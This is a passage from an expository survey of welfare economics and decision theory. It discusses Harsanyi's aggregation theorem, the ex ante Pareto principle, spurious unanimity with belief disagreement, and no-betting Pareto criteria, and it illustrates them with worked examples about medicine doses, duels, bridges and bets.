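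Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, take a different route, and grant Sen an independent notion of well-being. They imagine a classical utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being, $\sum_i w_i$. They assume only that each person's preferences agree with $w_i$ about which riskless outcomes are better for that person, and that the utilitarian can extend the ranking to lotteries while satisfying expected utility and ex ante Pareto. By Harsanyi's theorem, the extended ranking uses a weighted sum of the lottery-based utilities $u_i$. But it must also agree with total well-being wherever there is no risk. So there must be an increasing function $F$ with

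$$F\Big(\sum_i w_i\Big)=\sum_i a_i\,u_i(w_i).$$

On the right-hand side, raising Ann's well-being by one unit adds the same amount however well off Bob is. If people's well-being can vary independently, the left-hand side can have this property only if $F$ is a straight-line function. Each $u_i$ is then a straight-line function of $w_i$, so Harsanyi's scale and the utilitarian's differ at most in their unit and zero point. Any other planner who meets Harsanyi's premises therefore maximises a weighted sum of well-being.

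In the square-root example, the outcomes (100, 0), (0, 100) and (50, 50) have the same total well-being, but no weights give all three the same sum of square roots, so the extension that Fleurbaey and Mongin assume is impossible. Ann would rather have a sure 36 than an even chance of 100 or 0, but a utilitarian who cares about expected well-being would give her the gamble, because it is worth 50 on average. Sen can say that such a utilitarian is right to violate ex ante Pareto. Fleurbaey and Mongin's reply therefore works against someone who accepts ex ante Pareto and still denies that Harsanyi's theorem is relevant to utilitarianism.

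The complaint about weights matters more for a planner who cannot compare Ann's utility with Bob's, and neither reply removes it. Greaves accepts it outright, and Fleurbaey and Mongin acknowledge that they don't derive equal weights.

### Fair chances and fair outcomes

Peter Diamond, another economist, attacked the second premise in 1967. Suppose Ann and Bob have the same illness and there is one indivisible dose of medicine. The dose is worth 10 to whoever gets it, and going without is worth 0. Assume for this example that these numbers are comparable. Diamond's planner is indifferent between giving the dose to Ann and giving it to Bob, but prefers tossing a coin to either, because the toss gives both a chance. Nobody who maximises expected utility can have these preferences, because the toss is a mixture of two options that the planner ranks as equal, so it has the same expected utility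 as each of them.

Ex ante Pareto doesn't cause this conflict. Ann prefers getting the dose and Bob prefers the toss, so the criterion doesn't rank the two options.

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people deciding for society should, if anything, meet higher standards of rationality than they do in private life. This assumes that preferring a toss is irrational, which Diamond denied. A better reply is to describe the outcomes more fully. Losing a fair toss and being passed over without one are different outcomes for Bob. If he minds being passed over more, his utilities should reflect that, and preferring the toss can then be consistent with expected utility theory. This works only if Bob minds, so if unfairness is bad even when nobody cares about it, a sum of the stakeholders' utilities leaves it out.

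Suppose the dose can be split, and that half a dose is worth 4 to each. The toss gives each an expected utility of 5, so Ann and Bob both prefer it to splitting, and their shared belief about the coin is correct. But the toss is certain to leave one of them with nothing. Some decisions about cancer screening have this structure. If the burdens of screening slightly outweigh its expected benefits for each person, everyone has better prospects without it, although a few people whose cancers go undetected will die early.

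Egalitarians disagree about which of these facts should count. *Ex ante* egalitarians want people's prospects to be equal, while *ex post* egalitarians care about how equal the final outcomes are. A square root again gives a simple way to favour the worse off. The ex ante version takes the square root of each person's expected utility and adds the results. The ex post version adds the square roots of the final utilities and then takes the expectation. (Philosophers usually call formulas of this kind prioritarian, because they give extra weight to people who are badly off without measuring inequality as such.)

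| Rule | Dose to Ann | Coin toss | Split dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of expected utilities | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Ex ante egalitarian | 3.2 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Ex post egalitarian | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.0 |

The ex ante rule ranks a toss above giving Ann the dose, as Diamond does, and satisfies ex ante Pareto, but it violates expected utility for society. The ex post rule satisfies expected utility but violates ex ante Pareto, because it splits the dose even when both patients prefer a toss. It also ranks a toss no higher than giving Ann the dose. Many people would toss for an indivisible dose and split a divisible one, which means they have to reject both expected utility for society and ex ante Pareto.

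When decisions come in stages, the ex ante rule can lead the planner to abandon a plan that everyone preferred. Suppose someone tosses the coin before the planner chooses, and Ann wins. Giving her the whole dose now scores 3.2 and splitting it scores 4.0, so the planner splits it. The same happens if Bob wins. Before the toss, the planner and both patients preferred letting the coin decide to splitting the dose, yet the planner splits it whoever wins. Gustafsson raises an objection of this general kind in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*. The planner can avoid the problem by making a binding commitment or by counting the chance that the loser has already had, but either way the planner can no longer judge each choice only by what could still happen.

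Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve argue against ex ante Pareto itself by appealing to what the planner would do with full information, an argument that Greaves mentions. An ex post egalitarian who knew the coin would favour Ann would split the dose, and so would one who knew it would favour Bob. The planner already knows that the coin will favour one of them, so on their view there is no reason to wait for the result. Both patients prefer the toss only because neither knows who will lose.

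Harsanyi's other main argument for utilitarianism, the *impartial observer* argument, supports the opposite conclusion. He asked what people would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone in the group. To an observer with an even chance of being Ann or Bob, the toss is worth 5 and the split 4. Giving Ann the dose outright is also worth 5, since the observer already has an even chance of being Ann and a further toss adds nothing. Critics such as Brian Barry doubt that self-interested choices made in ignorance tell us what is right. The observer's ignorance is also hypothetical, since Bob knows that he is Bob.

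On balance, the case for following unanimity seems strong here. Both patients understand the gamble, hold the same correct beliefs and accept that one of them will lose. A planner who splits the dose anyway can't claim to serve either patient's interests as that patient sees them, and has to argue, as some people believe, that equality matters enough to override what both want. But both egalitarian formulas, like maximin, require comparisons of how well off people are, so a planner with no accepted comparisons cannot use them. Crude comparisons may be enough, though, when one person dies and another lives.

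### Whose prospects count

These arguments assume that each person has one set of prospects. Anna Mahtani (2017), in *The ex ante Pareto principle*, argues that a person's prospects can depend on how we describe that person. She starts from a puzzle from the philosopher Gottlob Frege. The ancient Greeks called Venus "Hesperus" when they saw it in the evening and "Phosphorus" when they saw it in the morning. Someone who didn't know these were the same planet could reasonably believe one thing about Hesperus and another about Phosphorus.

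Mahtani's *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* (2020) applies this to a doctor, Penelope, who has one dose of medicine and two patients on the way, Alice and Belinda. The receptionist reports that a Ms Smith has arrived and that a Ms Jones is delayed. Penelope knows these are her two patients but has no idea which is which, so she gives each possibility a probability of one half. As before, a full dose is worth 10, half a dose 4 and no dose 0. She can give the full dose to whoever arrived first or split it between the two patients.

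| Policy | Alice | Belinda | Ms Smith | Ms Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Split the dose | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

When the patients are identified by first name, both have better prospects if Penelope treats the first arrival, so that policy dominates. But when the same two people are identified by surname, one gains and the other loses, so neither policy dominates, even though Penelope's beliefs haven't changed.

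The problem also arises without a mix-up at reception. If a coin has landed out of sight, we can define "Frank" as Chris if it landed heads and Dom if it landed tails, and "Fred" as the other one. We can invent names like these under almost any uncertainty. Mahtani argues that we can't exclude them as artificial, because Penelope might come to know a great deal about Frank without ever learning whether he is Chris. Choosing one set of names as the morally relevant one would bring in the kind of judgement that the Pareto principle was supposed to avoid.

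She considers two ways to complete the principle. One is that a policy dominates if it does so under *at least one* set of names. In nearly all cases this turns the principle into utilitarianism. Suppose six people have expected welfare of 6, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1. An unseen die roll can define six new names, each equally likely to belong to any of the six people, so every new name has an expected welfare of 2. A policy with a higher total is therefore better for everyone under these names. The argument adds up different people's welfare, so a planner who cannot compare people's welfare cannot use it. The medical example still works without comparisons, because in both of Penelope's states Ms Smith is better off with the full dose and Ms Jones is worse off without any.

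Mahtani prefers to require dominance under *every* set of names. Bovens (2024), in *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle*, opposes this repair, which does greatly narrow the principle. For example, a vaccine might benefit everybody except one person in a million, whom it is certain to harm slightly and whom nobody can identify beforehand. Each named individual has better prospects with the vaccine, but "the person who will be harmed" does not, so the vaccine would no longer count as a Pareto improvement. The repaired principle still applies to risks that everyone bears together, but not to many risks that are sure to produce a victim, which are the cases where ex post egalitarians already object to ex ante Pareto.

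Gustafsson and Kacper Kowalczyk defend the original principle in *Ex Ante Pareto and the Opaque-Identity Puzzle* (2025). Another reply is available if the principle is about what stakeholders prefer rather than what the planner expects for them. Mahtani calculates prospects from the decision-maker's probabilities, and Penelope can think of her patients under several names. But Alice thinks of herself as "me". If neither patient knows who arrived first, both want Penelope to treat the first arrival. If Alice can see that the waiting room is empty, she wants that policy and Belinda wants the split, so they are not unanimous. In each case, the patients' own points of view determine a single set of preferences, so there is no need to decide which names matter. The drawback is that the verdict now depends on the stakeholders' beliefs, which may differ.

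## Agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs

Two gentlemen have agreed to fight a duel at dawn, although either could still back down. One will win and the other will die. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, use this case to argue that a planner need not follow unanimous preferences when beliefs conflict. Each man values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5. Suppose each gives himself a 90 percent chance of winning. Each then expects

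$$0.9\cdot 1+0.1\cdot(-5)=0.4$$

from the duel, so both prefer it to staying at home, and the duel Pareto dominates no duel.

No shared belief would make both men want to fight. If $p$ is the probability that the first man wins, the duel is worth $p-5(1-p)=6p-5$ to him and $(1-p)-5p=1-6p$ to his opponent. The first man wants to fight only if he believes $p$ is above 5/6, and the second only if he believes it is below 1/6. A planner who doesn't know which man is the better shot can therefore still tell that their beliefs can't both be accurate.

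Mongin's *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997) calls this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*. The men disagree about which outcome is better and about which is likely, and the two disagreements cancel out. Ordinary trade also depends on differences between people, but Gilboa and colleagues distinguish trade based on tastes from trade based on incompatible beliefs. If Ann swaps her apple for Bob's orange because their tastes differ, both are still glad of the swap afterwards.

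In a working version of *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2001) deny only that the men's agreement is a reason to prefer the duel. They allow that a liberal society might have no preference about duels, and that a paternalistic one might favour them on other grounds. They add a case in which nobody's tastes conflict. Mary likes coffee better than tea and chooses the first of two cups because she thinks it holds the coffee. Nobody else cares which cup she drinks, but they are all convinced that she has the cups the wrong way round. The strong Pareto principle ranks the first cup higher, since Mary prefers it and nobody objects.

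Mongin shows that if two people rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, any difference in their beliefs, even one much smaller than the duellists', is enough for spurious agreement, as long as events can be divided finely. Suppose Ann puts the chance of rain at 30 percent and Bob puts it at 20 percent. Let $E$ be the event that it rains or a fair ten-sided die shows 1, 2 or 3. Ann gives $E$ a probability of $0.3+0.7\times0.3=0.51$, and Bob gives it $0.2+0.8\times0.3=0.44$. One policy gives Ann her favourite outcome if $E$ happens and Bob his favourite if it doesn't. Both prefer it to the policy that does the reverse.

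### Whether agreement needs shared reasons

People often defend the Pareto criterion by appealing to democracy or to welfare. Mongin thinks that neither defence fits. A candidate can win every vote even though some voters prefer a rival and have strategic reasons for not saying so, so a unanimous decision is different from a unanimous preference. People can also prefer what is bad for them, as many smokers do. If unanimous preference has authority, it needs some other basis, and Mongin's argument about what that could be has three premises:

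- The planner must have a reason for ranking the policy that everyone prefers above the alternative.
- The bare fact that people prefer it is not such a reason.
- The planner may take reasons only from people's preferences and from their own reasons for holding them.

Any authority unanimity has must therefore come from the reasons behind it. In expected utility theory, those reasons are each person's probabilities and utilities. When everybody has the same reasons, the planner can adopt them. The duellists' reasons contradict each other, and under the third premise, the planner cannot use a further principle to decide between them. Their agreement thus gives the planner no reason to prefer or oppose the duel.

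Mongin's example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a richer neighbour that has modernised fast. Some people in the poor country expect the bridge to bring in so many foreign goods and techniques that it will end a way of life they consider backward. The rest love that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. Both groups want the bridge, and an international organisation is ready to pay for it. Mongin holds that the organisation should not use this agreement to justify funding the bridge.

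The second premise is the easiest to dispute. Mongin supports it by pointing out that his taste for books does not by itself give libraries a claim on public money, and he sees no reason this would change if everybody shared the taste. Someone who thinks a group is entitled to whatever all its members want will reject the premise, and nothing in the argument forces them to accept it.

The argument may also apply too widely, since it doesn't depend on uncertainty. Mongin changes the example so that everyone knows the bridge will both end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants the first effect enough to put up with the second, and the other group does the reverse. He calls this agreement spurious too, but both groups will get what they expected and will still prefer it to having no bridge. Most political compromises work like this, and it is hard to see what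 a planner would protect anyone from by ignoring them. In the original example, by contrast, at least one group has badly misjudged what the bridge will do, so conflicting beliefs are a better ground for suspicion than conflicting reasons in general.

### Why the planner's weights change from state to state

A separate objection to ex ante Pareto comes from a theorem. Suppose a city can build a park near Ann's house, near Bob's house or not at all. Each values a park near their own house at 1 and the other two outcomes at 0. Ann thinks the governing party in a distant country has an 80 percent chance of winning the next election, and Bob thinks it has a 20 percent chance. Neither cares who wins.

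Consider a policy that puts the park near Ann if the governing party wins and near Bob if it loses. Ann and Bob each expect 0.8 from it. The reverse policy is worth 0.2 to each, so ex ante Pareto requires the planner to prefer the first. If the planner maximises expected utility, with probability $q$ that the governing party wins and utility function $v$, this means that

$$(2q-1)\,[\,v(\text{near Ann})-v(\text{near Bob})\,]>0.$$

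Both factors must have the same sign. A planner who agrees with Ann that the governing party will probably win must also prefer her site, and a planner who agrees with Bob that it will probably lose must prefer his. The planner cannot be neutral about either the election or the park.

The general result builds on Harsanyi's theorem. His separation argument still works when beliefs differ, because mixing two policies still averages each person's expected utility. So the planner's value for a policy $f$ must, apart from a constant, be a weighted sum of the stakeholders' expected utilities, each worked out with that person's own probabilities:

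$$W(f)=\sum_i w_i\,U_i(f)=\sum_s\sum_i w_i\,p_i(s)\,u_i(f(s)).$$

In state $s$, person $i$'s utility counts with weight $w_i\,p_i(s)$. If $w_{\text{Ann}}=w_{\text{Bob}}$, Ann counts four times as much as Bob when the governing party wins, and Bob counts four times as much as Ann when it loses. The planner then ranks Ann's site higher in one state and Bob's in the other, which nobody with a single utility function over outcomes can do. Changing $w$ still leaves the ratio of Ann's weight to Bob's different in the two states. If Ann's $w$ is five times Bob's, for example, the ratio is 20 to 1 when the party wins and 5 to 4 when it loses.

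To see that only an extreme solution remains, suppose that $W$ is an expected utility with probabilities $q(s)$ and a utility function $v$. In every state, $q(s)\,v$ must then equal $\sum_i w_i\,p_i(s)\,u_i$ apart from a constant. If people's tastes are different enough, there is only one way to write $v$ as a weighted sum of the $u_i$, with coefficients $c_i$ say, and matching terms gives

$$q(s)\,c_i=w_i\,p_i(s)\quad\text{for every } s.$$

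Summing over the states gives $c_i=w_i$, because probabilities sum to 1. So if $w_i$ is not zero, $p_i(s)=q(s)$ in every state, which means that everyone whose utility counts must share the planner's beliefs. Ann and Bob hold different beliefs, so at least one of them must get no weight.

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, proved an early version of this result. They considered general procedures that form the group's beliefs from individual beliefs and its values from individual values, adopt any belief that everyone shares, and always yield Pareto-optimal choices. The only such procedures take the group's beliefs from one person. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached a similar conclusion within Savage's theory. Like Harsanyi, he considered a single, fixed set of preferences,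 so a planner cannot avoid his result by letting the procedure vary with the people involved.

### What the theorem assumes

Ex ante Pareto can prevent a planner from combining stakeholders' views when they differ in both beliefs and tastes. This result assumes that the stakeholders and the planner all maximise subjective expected utility, and that the value of an outcome does not depend on the state in which it occurs. Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* gives the exact conditions for two people: their probabilities differ, and neither person's utility function is a rescaled version of the other's, even with the sign reversed. Under the weak Pareto principle, the planner must then copy one person's beliefs and tastes. Under the strong principle, even that fails, because a planner who copies Ann is indifferent whenever Ann is, including when the strong principle requires the planner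 to follow Bob's strict preference.

The condition on tastes matters because it rules out an odd solution. If the city had to build the park at one of the two sites, Ann's and Bob's tastes would be exact opposites. A planner who gave Ann five times as much weight as Bob would then have the same ranking as someone who shares Ann's tastes and thinks the governing party has a 95 percent chance of winning. The planner would be more confident of that party's victory than either Ann or Bob, even though both have positive weight.

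With more people, what weak Pareto requires depends on two conditions. If for each person there are two lotteries that everyone else ranks as equal and that person does not, the planner must take one person's probabilities, although several people who share those probabilities can all keep some weight. If no person's probabilities can be written as a weighted combination of the others', the planner must take one person's utilities. When both conditions hold, the planner must take both probabilities and utilities from the same person.

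The theorem also requires the planner to rank a very wide range of policies, including unrealistic ones such as letting a foreign election decide where a park goes. A planner with only three actual proposals can often find probabilities and utilities that fit all the unanimous preferences among them, but those probabilities may have little to do with the evidence.

Mongin observes that the proof works only if ex ante Pareto applies to at least one genuine agreement and at least one spurious one. If it applies only where people agree on both probabilities and utilities, the contradiction disappears and the planner can give weight to more than one person. This is why the duel is relevant to the theorem. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler worry that a ruling party might use the impossibility as an excuse to ignore minorities, since it seems to show that nobody can represent everyone. They answer that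 nobody should have accepted the theorem's premise that ex ante Pareto applies even to spurious agreements.

### Giving up ex ante Pareto

Most writers on the theorem take that route and keep expected utility for the planner. One group, which Mongin calls the *ex post school*, follows unanimity only about outcomes and evaluates policies using the planner's own probabilities. With equal weights, either result of the duel scores $1-5=-4$, so whatever the planner believes, the duel scores less than no duel, which scores 0.

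Mongin notes that this school says almost nothing about where the planner's probabilities should come from. He also thinks John Broome and others have a forceful objection, that the line between outcomes and uncertain prospects is arbitrary. "No duel", which decision theorists treat as a final outcome, is the start of two lives that could go well or badly, and the men may disagree about how they will go. Nearly every outcome is a gamble when described in more detail. A planner who follows unanimity about outcomes but ignores it about gambles is therefore relying on how finely someone happened to describe the problem, much as Savage's small worlds depend on judgment.

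A planner who gives up ex ante Pareto can still use people's preferences as evidence. Mongin imagines an urn in which only a few of the balls are white, say one in ten. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. The planner, who sees neither ball, asks each of them whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Someone who has drawn a white ball expects the other to have drawn a black one, so gives odd a probability of 90 percent. Someone who has drawn a black ball expects the same, so gives even a probability of 90 percent. If both answer "odd", both must have drawn white, so the planner should conclude from their answers that the number is certainly even, although each of them believes it is probably odd.

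In this case the two people hold the same belief with the same confidence, so shared beliefs do not always make agreement trustworthy. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler propose a restricted principle that follows unanimity only where everyone agrees on the relevant probabilities. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) similarly points out that this principle's verdict can contradict what all the stakeholders would prefer if they pooled their private information.

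### Letting social values depend on the state

A planner can instead keep ex ante Pareto and accept weights that change with the state. *Fair social decision under uncertainty and belief disagreements* (Hayashi and Lombardi, 2018) credits Christopher Chambers and Hayashi with tracing the impossibility to these weights. In its example, one person expects sun and another expects rain, so the planner should give more resources to the first if the sun shines and to the second if it rains.

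Suppose that ten units of food are to be divided between Ann and Bob. Ann thinks the probability of sun is 0.8, Bob thinks it is 0.2, and each person's utility is the natural logarithm of the amount they get. With equal $w$, the sum $W$ is highest when Ann gets 8 units in the sun and 2 in the rain, and Bob gets the rest. Each then has an expected utility of about 1.80, compared with 1.61 from a guaranteed 5 units. Traders with different forecasts would arrange something similar. Once the weather is known, however, one person has 8 units and the other has 2, even though neither earned or needed the extra food. A planner who then went back to equal weights would want to divide the food again, so the arrangement lasts only if the planner has committed to it.

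The weights seem harder to justify in the duel. If the first man wins, his utility of 1 has weight 0.9 and the dead man's −5 has weight 0.1, so the planner scores the result at $0.9-0.5=0.4$. The dead man counts for one ninth as much as his killer because he thought he was unlikely to die. It seems strange that a person's interests should matter less in a disaster because they failed to foresee it.

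Mongin shows that if values can depend on the state without restriction, the impossibility disappears for every set of individual preferences, and any positive weights will work. But the planner's rankings then no longer determine the planner's probabilities, because one can double the probability of a state and halve all the values in it without changing any ranking. To recover the probabilities, Karni, Schmeidler and Vind suggested also asking people how they would rank policies if they held some given set of probabilities. One can infer from the answers how much people value outcomes in each state, and then infer their actual probabilities from their actual rankings. When Mongin applied this method to both the stakeholders and the planner, he found dictatorship again, though in some cases over only some of the states. He also doubted whether people can make sense of ranking policies by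 probabilities they don't hold.

### Denying that society needs expected utility

Peter Diamond rejected expected utility for society in order to defend fair coin tosses, and one might reject it here to keep ex ante Pareto. The planner would then rank policies by $W$ without claiming that the result is anyone's expected utility. *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle* (Zuber 2015) shows that a slightly weaker theory of choice is not enough to keep ex ante Pareto when beliefs differ. Zuber lets the planner combine the states in many ways, including cautious rules that give extra weight to bad ones. His main requirement is *statewise dominance*, which says that if the planner considers one policy's outcome at least as good as another's in every state, the planner must consider the policy at least as good. When each person's tastes differ from everyone else's in the way described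 earlier, such a planner can satisfy strong Pareto only if all the stakeholders maximise expected utility and have the same beliefs.

The duel shows how $W$ breaks this rule. When an outcome is certain, beliefs don't affect its score, because each person's probabilities sum to 1. With equal weights, the planner scores the certain death of either man at −4 and no duel at 0. The duel is sure to end in one of these deaths, but the planner scores it at $0.4+0.4=0.8$. The planner therefore prefers the duel to no duel, even though he ranks each of its possible results below no duel.

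That would be incoherent in a person. A defender can reply that $W$ only records what other people want, so it should not have to meet standards meant for someone with opinions. The reply is reasonable for an official whose job is to register other people's agreements. It is much less convincing for a planner who must choose a policy and answer for the results, because the planner knows in advance that every possible result will be one they consider worse.

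### Whether probabilities can be mistaken

Another defence is that the duellists' beliefs do not contradict each other, because on one reading of Savage, probabilities have no meaning of their own. Hayashi and Lombardi note that a person's choices alone can never separate how likely they think an event is from how much they care about outcomes if it happens. Theorists separate the two by assuming that utilities are on the same scale in every state. Mongin cites the case of a person who may live or die as the standard example where such assumptions look wrong.

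A duellist who gives himself a 90 percent chance of winning, with utilities of 1 for victory and −5 for death, values the duel at 0.4. So does one who gives himself an even chance, with utilities of 1.8 and −1, since $0.5\times1.8-0.5\times1=0.4$. A planner who knows only that both men prefer to fight can't tell whether they are overconfident or care more about honour than about staying alive. In the second case their beliefs agree, so the unanimity is not spurious.

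This is a good reason not to call an agreement spurious on the evidence of choices alone, but it doesn't show that beliefs cannot be wrong. A man who says he will probably win a duel is making a claim about the world. His record in earlier duels could be evidence against it, and the planner can ask him what he expects. An expert's estimate may also be better than his, as with Greenland's ice.

### Respect for people's own judgement

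A stronger defence of ex ante Pareto is that people are entitled to act on their own beliefs even when those beliefs are wrong. Hayashi and Lombardi (2016), in *Social decision under uncertainty and responsibility for beliefs*, note that the principle requires the planner to judge each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs, which makes sense if people are responsible for what they believe. They worry that departing too far from it leads to excessive paternalism, and conclude that one should neither rely on the principle nor exclude it altogether.

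Paternalism is usually criticised on the grounds that the planner's beliefs may be no better than the ones they replace. That criticism has little force against stopping the duel, because any belief the duellists could share would count against fighting. But each duellist can already see that at least one of them is wrong, and thinks it is the other, so the planner's main observation would not surprise them. If they have heard each other's reasons and still want to fight, it is harder to say that the planner understands something they have missed.

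It therefore matters a great deal whether they have heard each other's reasons. Robert Aumann proved that two people cannot disagree if they started with the same probabilities and their current probabilities are common knowledge. Two people in Mongin's urn example who both say "odd" would change their minds on hearing each other's answers. Any disagreement that remains after such an exchange must come from different starting probabilities or from a failure to reason as the theory requires. If people have not had this exchange, a planner can arrange it before deciding whether to follow them. This respects their judgement more than ignoring their agreement or acting on it immediately.

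Mongin's distinction between deciding and preferring limits this defence further. The duellists have agreed to fight, and others have some obligation not to interfere with a promise between adults, at least where nobody else gets hurt. The Pareto criterion depends only on what people prefer. A planner who learns from a survey that both groups would like the bridge knows their preferences but does not have their consent, and neither group has yet had a chance to learn what the other expects the bridge to do.

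## Pareto criteria that exclude bets

Ignoring unanimous preferences whenever people's beliefs differ would exclude duels and similar cases, but it would also exclude many sensible agreements, because people rarely hold exactly the same beliefs about anything uncertain. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa and colleagues propose a narrower restriction, under which the planner should follow a unanimous preference only if everyone could still have it while holding the same belief.

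### Two trades and an investment

Alice and Bob each have an apple and a banana. Alice likes one apple as much as two bananas, and Bob likes one banana as much as two apples. If each person's less preferred fruit counts as 1, both start with a utility of 3. If Alice takes both apples and Bob takes both bananas, each has a utility of 4.

Ann and Bill have a dollar each. Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year's time, and Bill thinks the chance is one third. They agree to a bet in which Ann gets both dollars if oil costs more than $100 and Bill gets both if it doesn't. Both care only about the expected amount of money they receive, so each values the bet at $\tfrac23\times2$, or about $1.33, and prefers it to keeping a dollar.

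Mathematically these are the same trade. Alice's utility from $x_1$ apples and $x_2$ bananas is $2x_1+x_2$. Ann's expected utility from $x_1$ dollars if oil is expensive and $x_2$ dollars if it is cheap is $\tfrac13(2x_1+x_2)$, which is the same function in different units. But Alice's coefficients reflect her tastes, while Ann's reflect her beliefs about the price of oil. Nobody will show Alice that she was wrong to prefer apples, but in a year either Ann or Bill will have lost a dollar.

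Different beliefs don't always make an agreement suspicious, though. Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose the $1 million it costs to start if it fails. She puts the chance of success at 90 percent but won't risk her own money. Barry, who runs an investment fund, puts the chance at only 30 percent. He is willing to provide the million in return for half the profit, because he is risk neutral and expects

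$$0.3\times5-0.7\times1=0.8$$

million dollars from the deal. Agnes gets $5 million or nothing, so she wants the deal as long as success is possible at all. Her belief is further from Barry's than Ann's is from Bill's, but the deal doesn't depend on the gap. If Barry came to share her optimism, he would want it even more.

### The shared-belief condition

Say that a change from policy $g$ to policy $f$ affects a stakeholder if there is at least one state in which they care which of the two policies the planner chose. Then $f$ *no-betting Pareto dominates* $g$ if it affects somebody and meets two conditions:

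- Everyone affected strictly prefers $f$ to $g$, given their own tastes and beliefs.
- There is a single probability distribution $p_0$ that would also make everyone affected strictly prefer $f$, so that for each of them

$$\sum_s p_0(s)\,u_i(f(s))>\sum_s p_0(s)\,u_i(g(s)).$$

The distribution $p_0$ is hypothetical. It doesn't have to be correct, and nobody has to believe it.

The fruit trade passes because it involves no uncertainty. The investment also passes. If both parties put the chance of success at $p$, Barry gains when $5p-(1-p)>0$, or $p$ is above one sixth, and Agnes gains at any positive $p$. The oil bet fails. If both parties put the chance of expensive oil at $p$, Ann expects $2p$ dollars and gains only if $p$ is above one half, while Bill expects $2(1-p)$ and gains only if $p$ is below one half. At exactly one half, neither gains or loses. If the bet cost even a cent to arrange,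 at least one of them would be worse off at every shared belief.

The same reasoning applies to any bet over money between people who start with no risk and don't enjoy risk for its own sake. If a bet raised everyone's expected utility under some shared belief, it would also have to raise everyone's expected wealth, since it only adds risk. That is impossible because a bet only moves existing money around, so total wealth is no larger in any state. The argument doesn't apply to insurance, where the parties start with risks to share, or to investment, which creates something new.

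### Checking the condition without knowing anyone's beliefs

Gilboa and colleagues' first theorem replaces the search for a shared belief with a condition on weights. Let $\lambda$ assign each affected person a non-negative weight, with the weights adding up to 1. A suitable $p_0$ exists exactly when, for *every* such $\lambda$, there is some state $s$ in which

$$\sum_i\lambda_i\,u_i(f(s))>\sum_i\lambda_i\,u_i(g(s)).$$

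In the oil bet, let Ann's weight be $\lambda$ and Bill's $1-\lambda$. Before the bet, the weighted sum is 1 in both states. Afterwards it is $2\lambda$ if oil is expensive and $2(1-\lambda)$ if it is cheap. For every $\lambda$ except one half, one of these is above 1. At one half both equal 1, so there is no shared belief under which Ann and Bill both expect to gain. The investment passes the test because success gives both Agnes and Barry another $5 million, which raises the weighted sum in that state whatever the weights are.

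The proof treats the problem as a game in which a proposer names a state and a critic names a stakeholder, and either may choose at random. The proposer scores whatever that stakeholder gains or loses from the change in that state, and the critic scores the opposite. If everyone expects to gain under some shared belief, the proposer can name states with the probabilities in that belief and score above zero on average, whichever stakeholder the critic names. A set of weights likewise gives the probabilities with which the critic names stakeholders. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the proposer has a winning strategy exactly when the critic loses on average under every set of weights, provided the proposer replies as well as possible. Against any fixed weights, the proposer does best by naming a single state, so the planner only has to check whether one state gives a positive weighted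 gain.

The theorem covers every choice of weights, so the weights here don't express a judgement about how much each person's utility counts, as they usually would. If we double Ann's utilities, the weights that show that the oil bet fails change from one half each to one third for Ann and two thirds for Bill. The bet still fails, so the planner doesn't have to decide which scale is right.

The weighted sums also contain no probabilities, so the planner can check for a shared belief without knowing what anyone believes. This helps because people may refuse to reveal their beliefs or may misreport them to get a deal approved. If two banks sign a contract voluntarily, a regulator knows that both prefer it. The banks would then only have to describe the possible states, their positions before and after the trade, and one belief that makes it worthwhile for both. Gilboa and colleagues suggest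 that the regulator could prescribe the utility functions, making a pension fund's more risk-averse than a hedge fund's. A planner choosing a public policy has a harder task, since no standard utility function describes how people feel about a new bridge, and they haven't signed a contract that reveals their preferences.

The paper's second theorem gives another reason to distrust agreements that no shared belief could support. Suppose several people make such an agreement about a change in their wealth. A bookmaker who knew only the agreement and their utility functions could design a set of side bets that at least some of them would accept from any riskless starting position, and could keep a fee. The bookmaker wouldn't need to know their probabilities, because the agreement reveals enough about how their beliefs conflict.

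### Stricter tests

Gilboa and colleagues' condition is permissive because it requires only one belief under which everyone is better off. Mongin's bridge meets this condition, for example, because both groups are better off if the bridge brings only a little extra convenience, assuming that the group that dislikes the old way of life still welcomes convenience. But that group expects the bridge to end the old way of life, which the other group loves.

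*Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2013) proposes a *unanimity* criterion that rules out the bridge. Everyone affected must prefer the change under each person's actual beliefs, so the change fails if anyone thinks another person is making a mistake by accepting it. In the paper's version of Ann and Bill's bet, which is about the stock market, Ann's father tells her that if her beliefs are right, she should have warned Bill off instead of taking advantage of his mistake. The oil bet fails for the same reason, since at Ann's belief of two thirds Bill expects to get only 67 cents back on his dollar. The investment passes because Agnes and Barry both gain at 30 percent and at 90 percent.

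They vary the investment example to show how the two criteria differ. Ada's company has the same prospects as Agnes's, but Ada would have to work 16 hours a day for three years. Suppose that she is risk neutral and that the work is as bad for her as losing $2 million. Her expected gain in millions of dollars is $0.9\times5-2=2.5$ at her own 90 percent probability of success, but $0.3\times5-2=-0.5$ at her investor's 30 percent. The investor is happy to fund her but would advise his own daughter not to do the same. The deal satisfies no-betting dominance, because both would want it at 90 percent, but it fails the unanimity criterion, because Ada would not want it at 30 percent.

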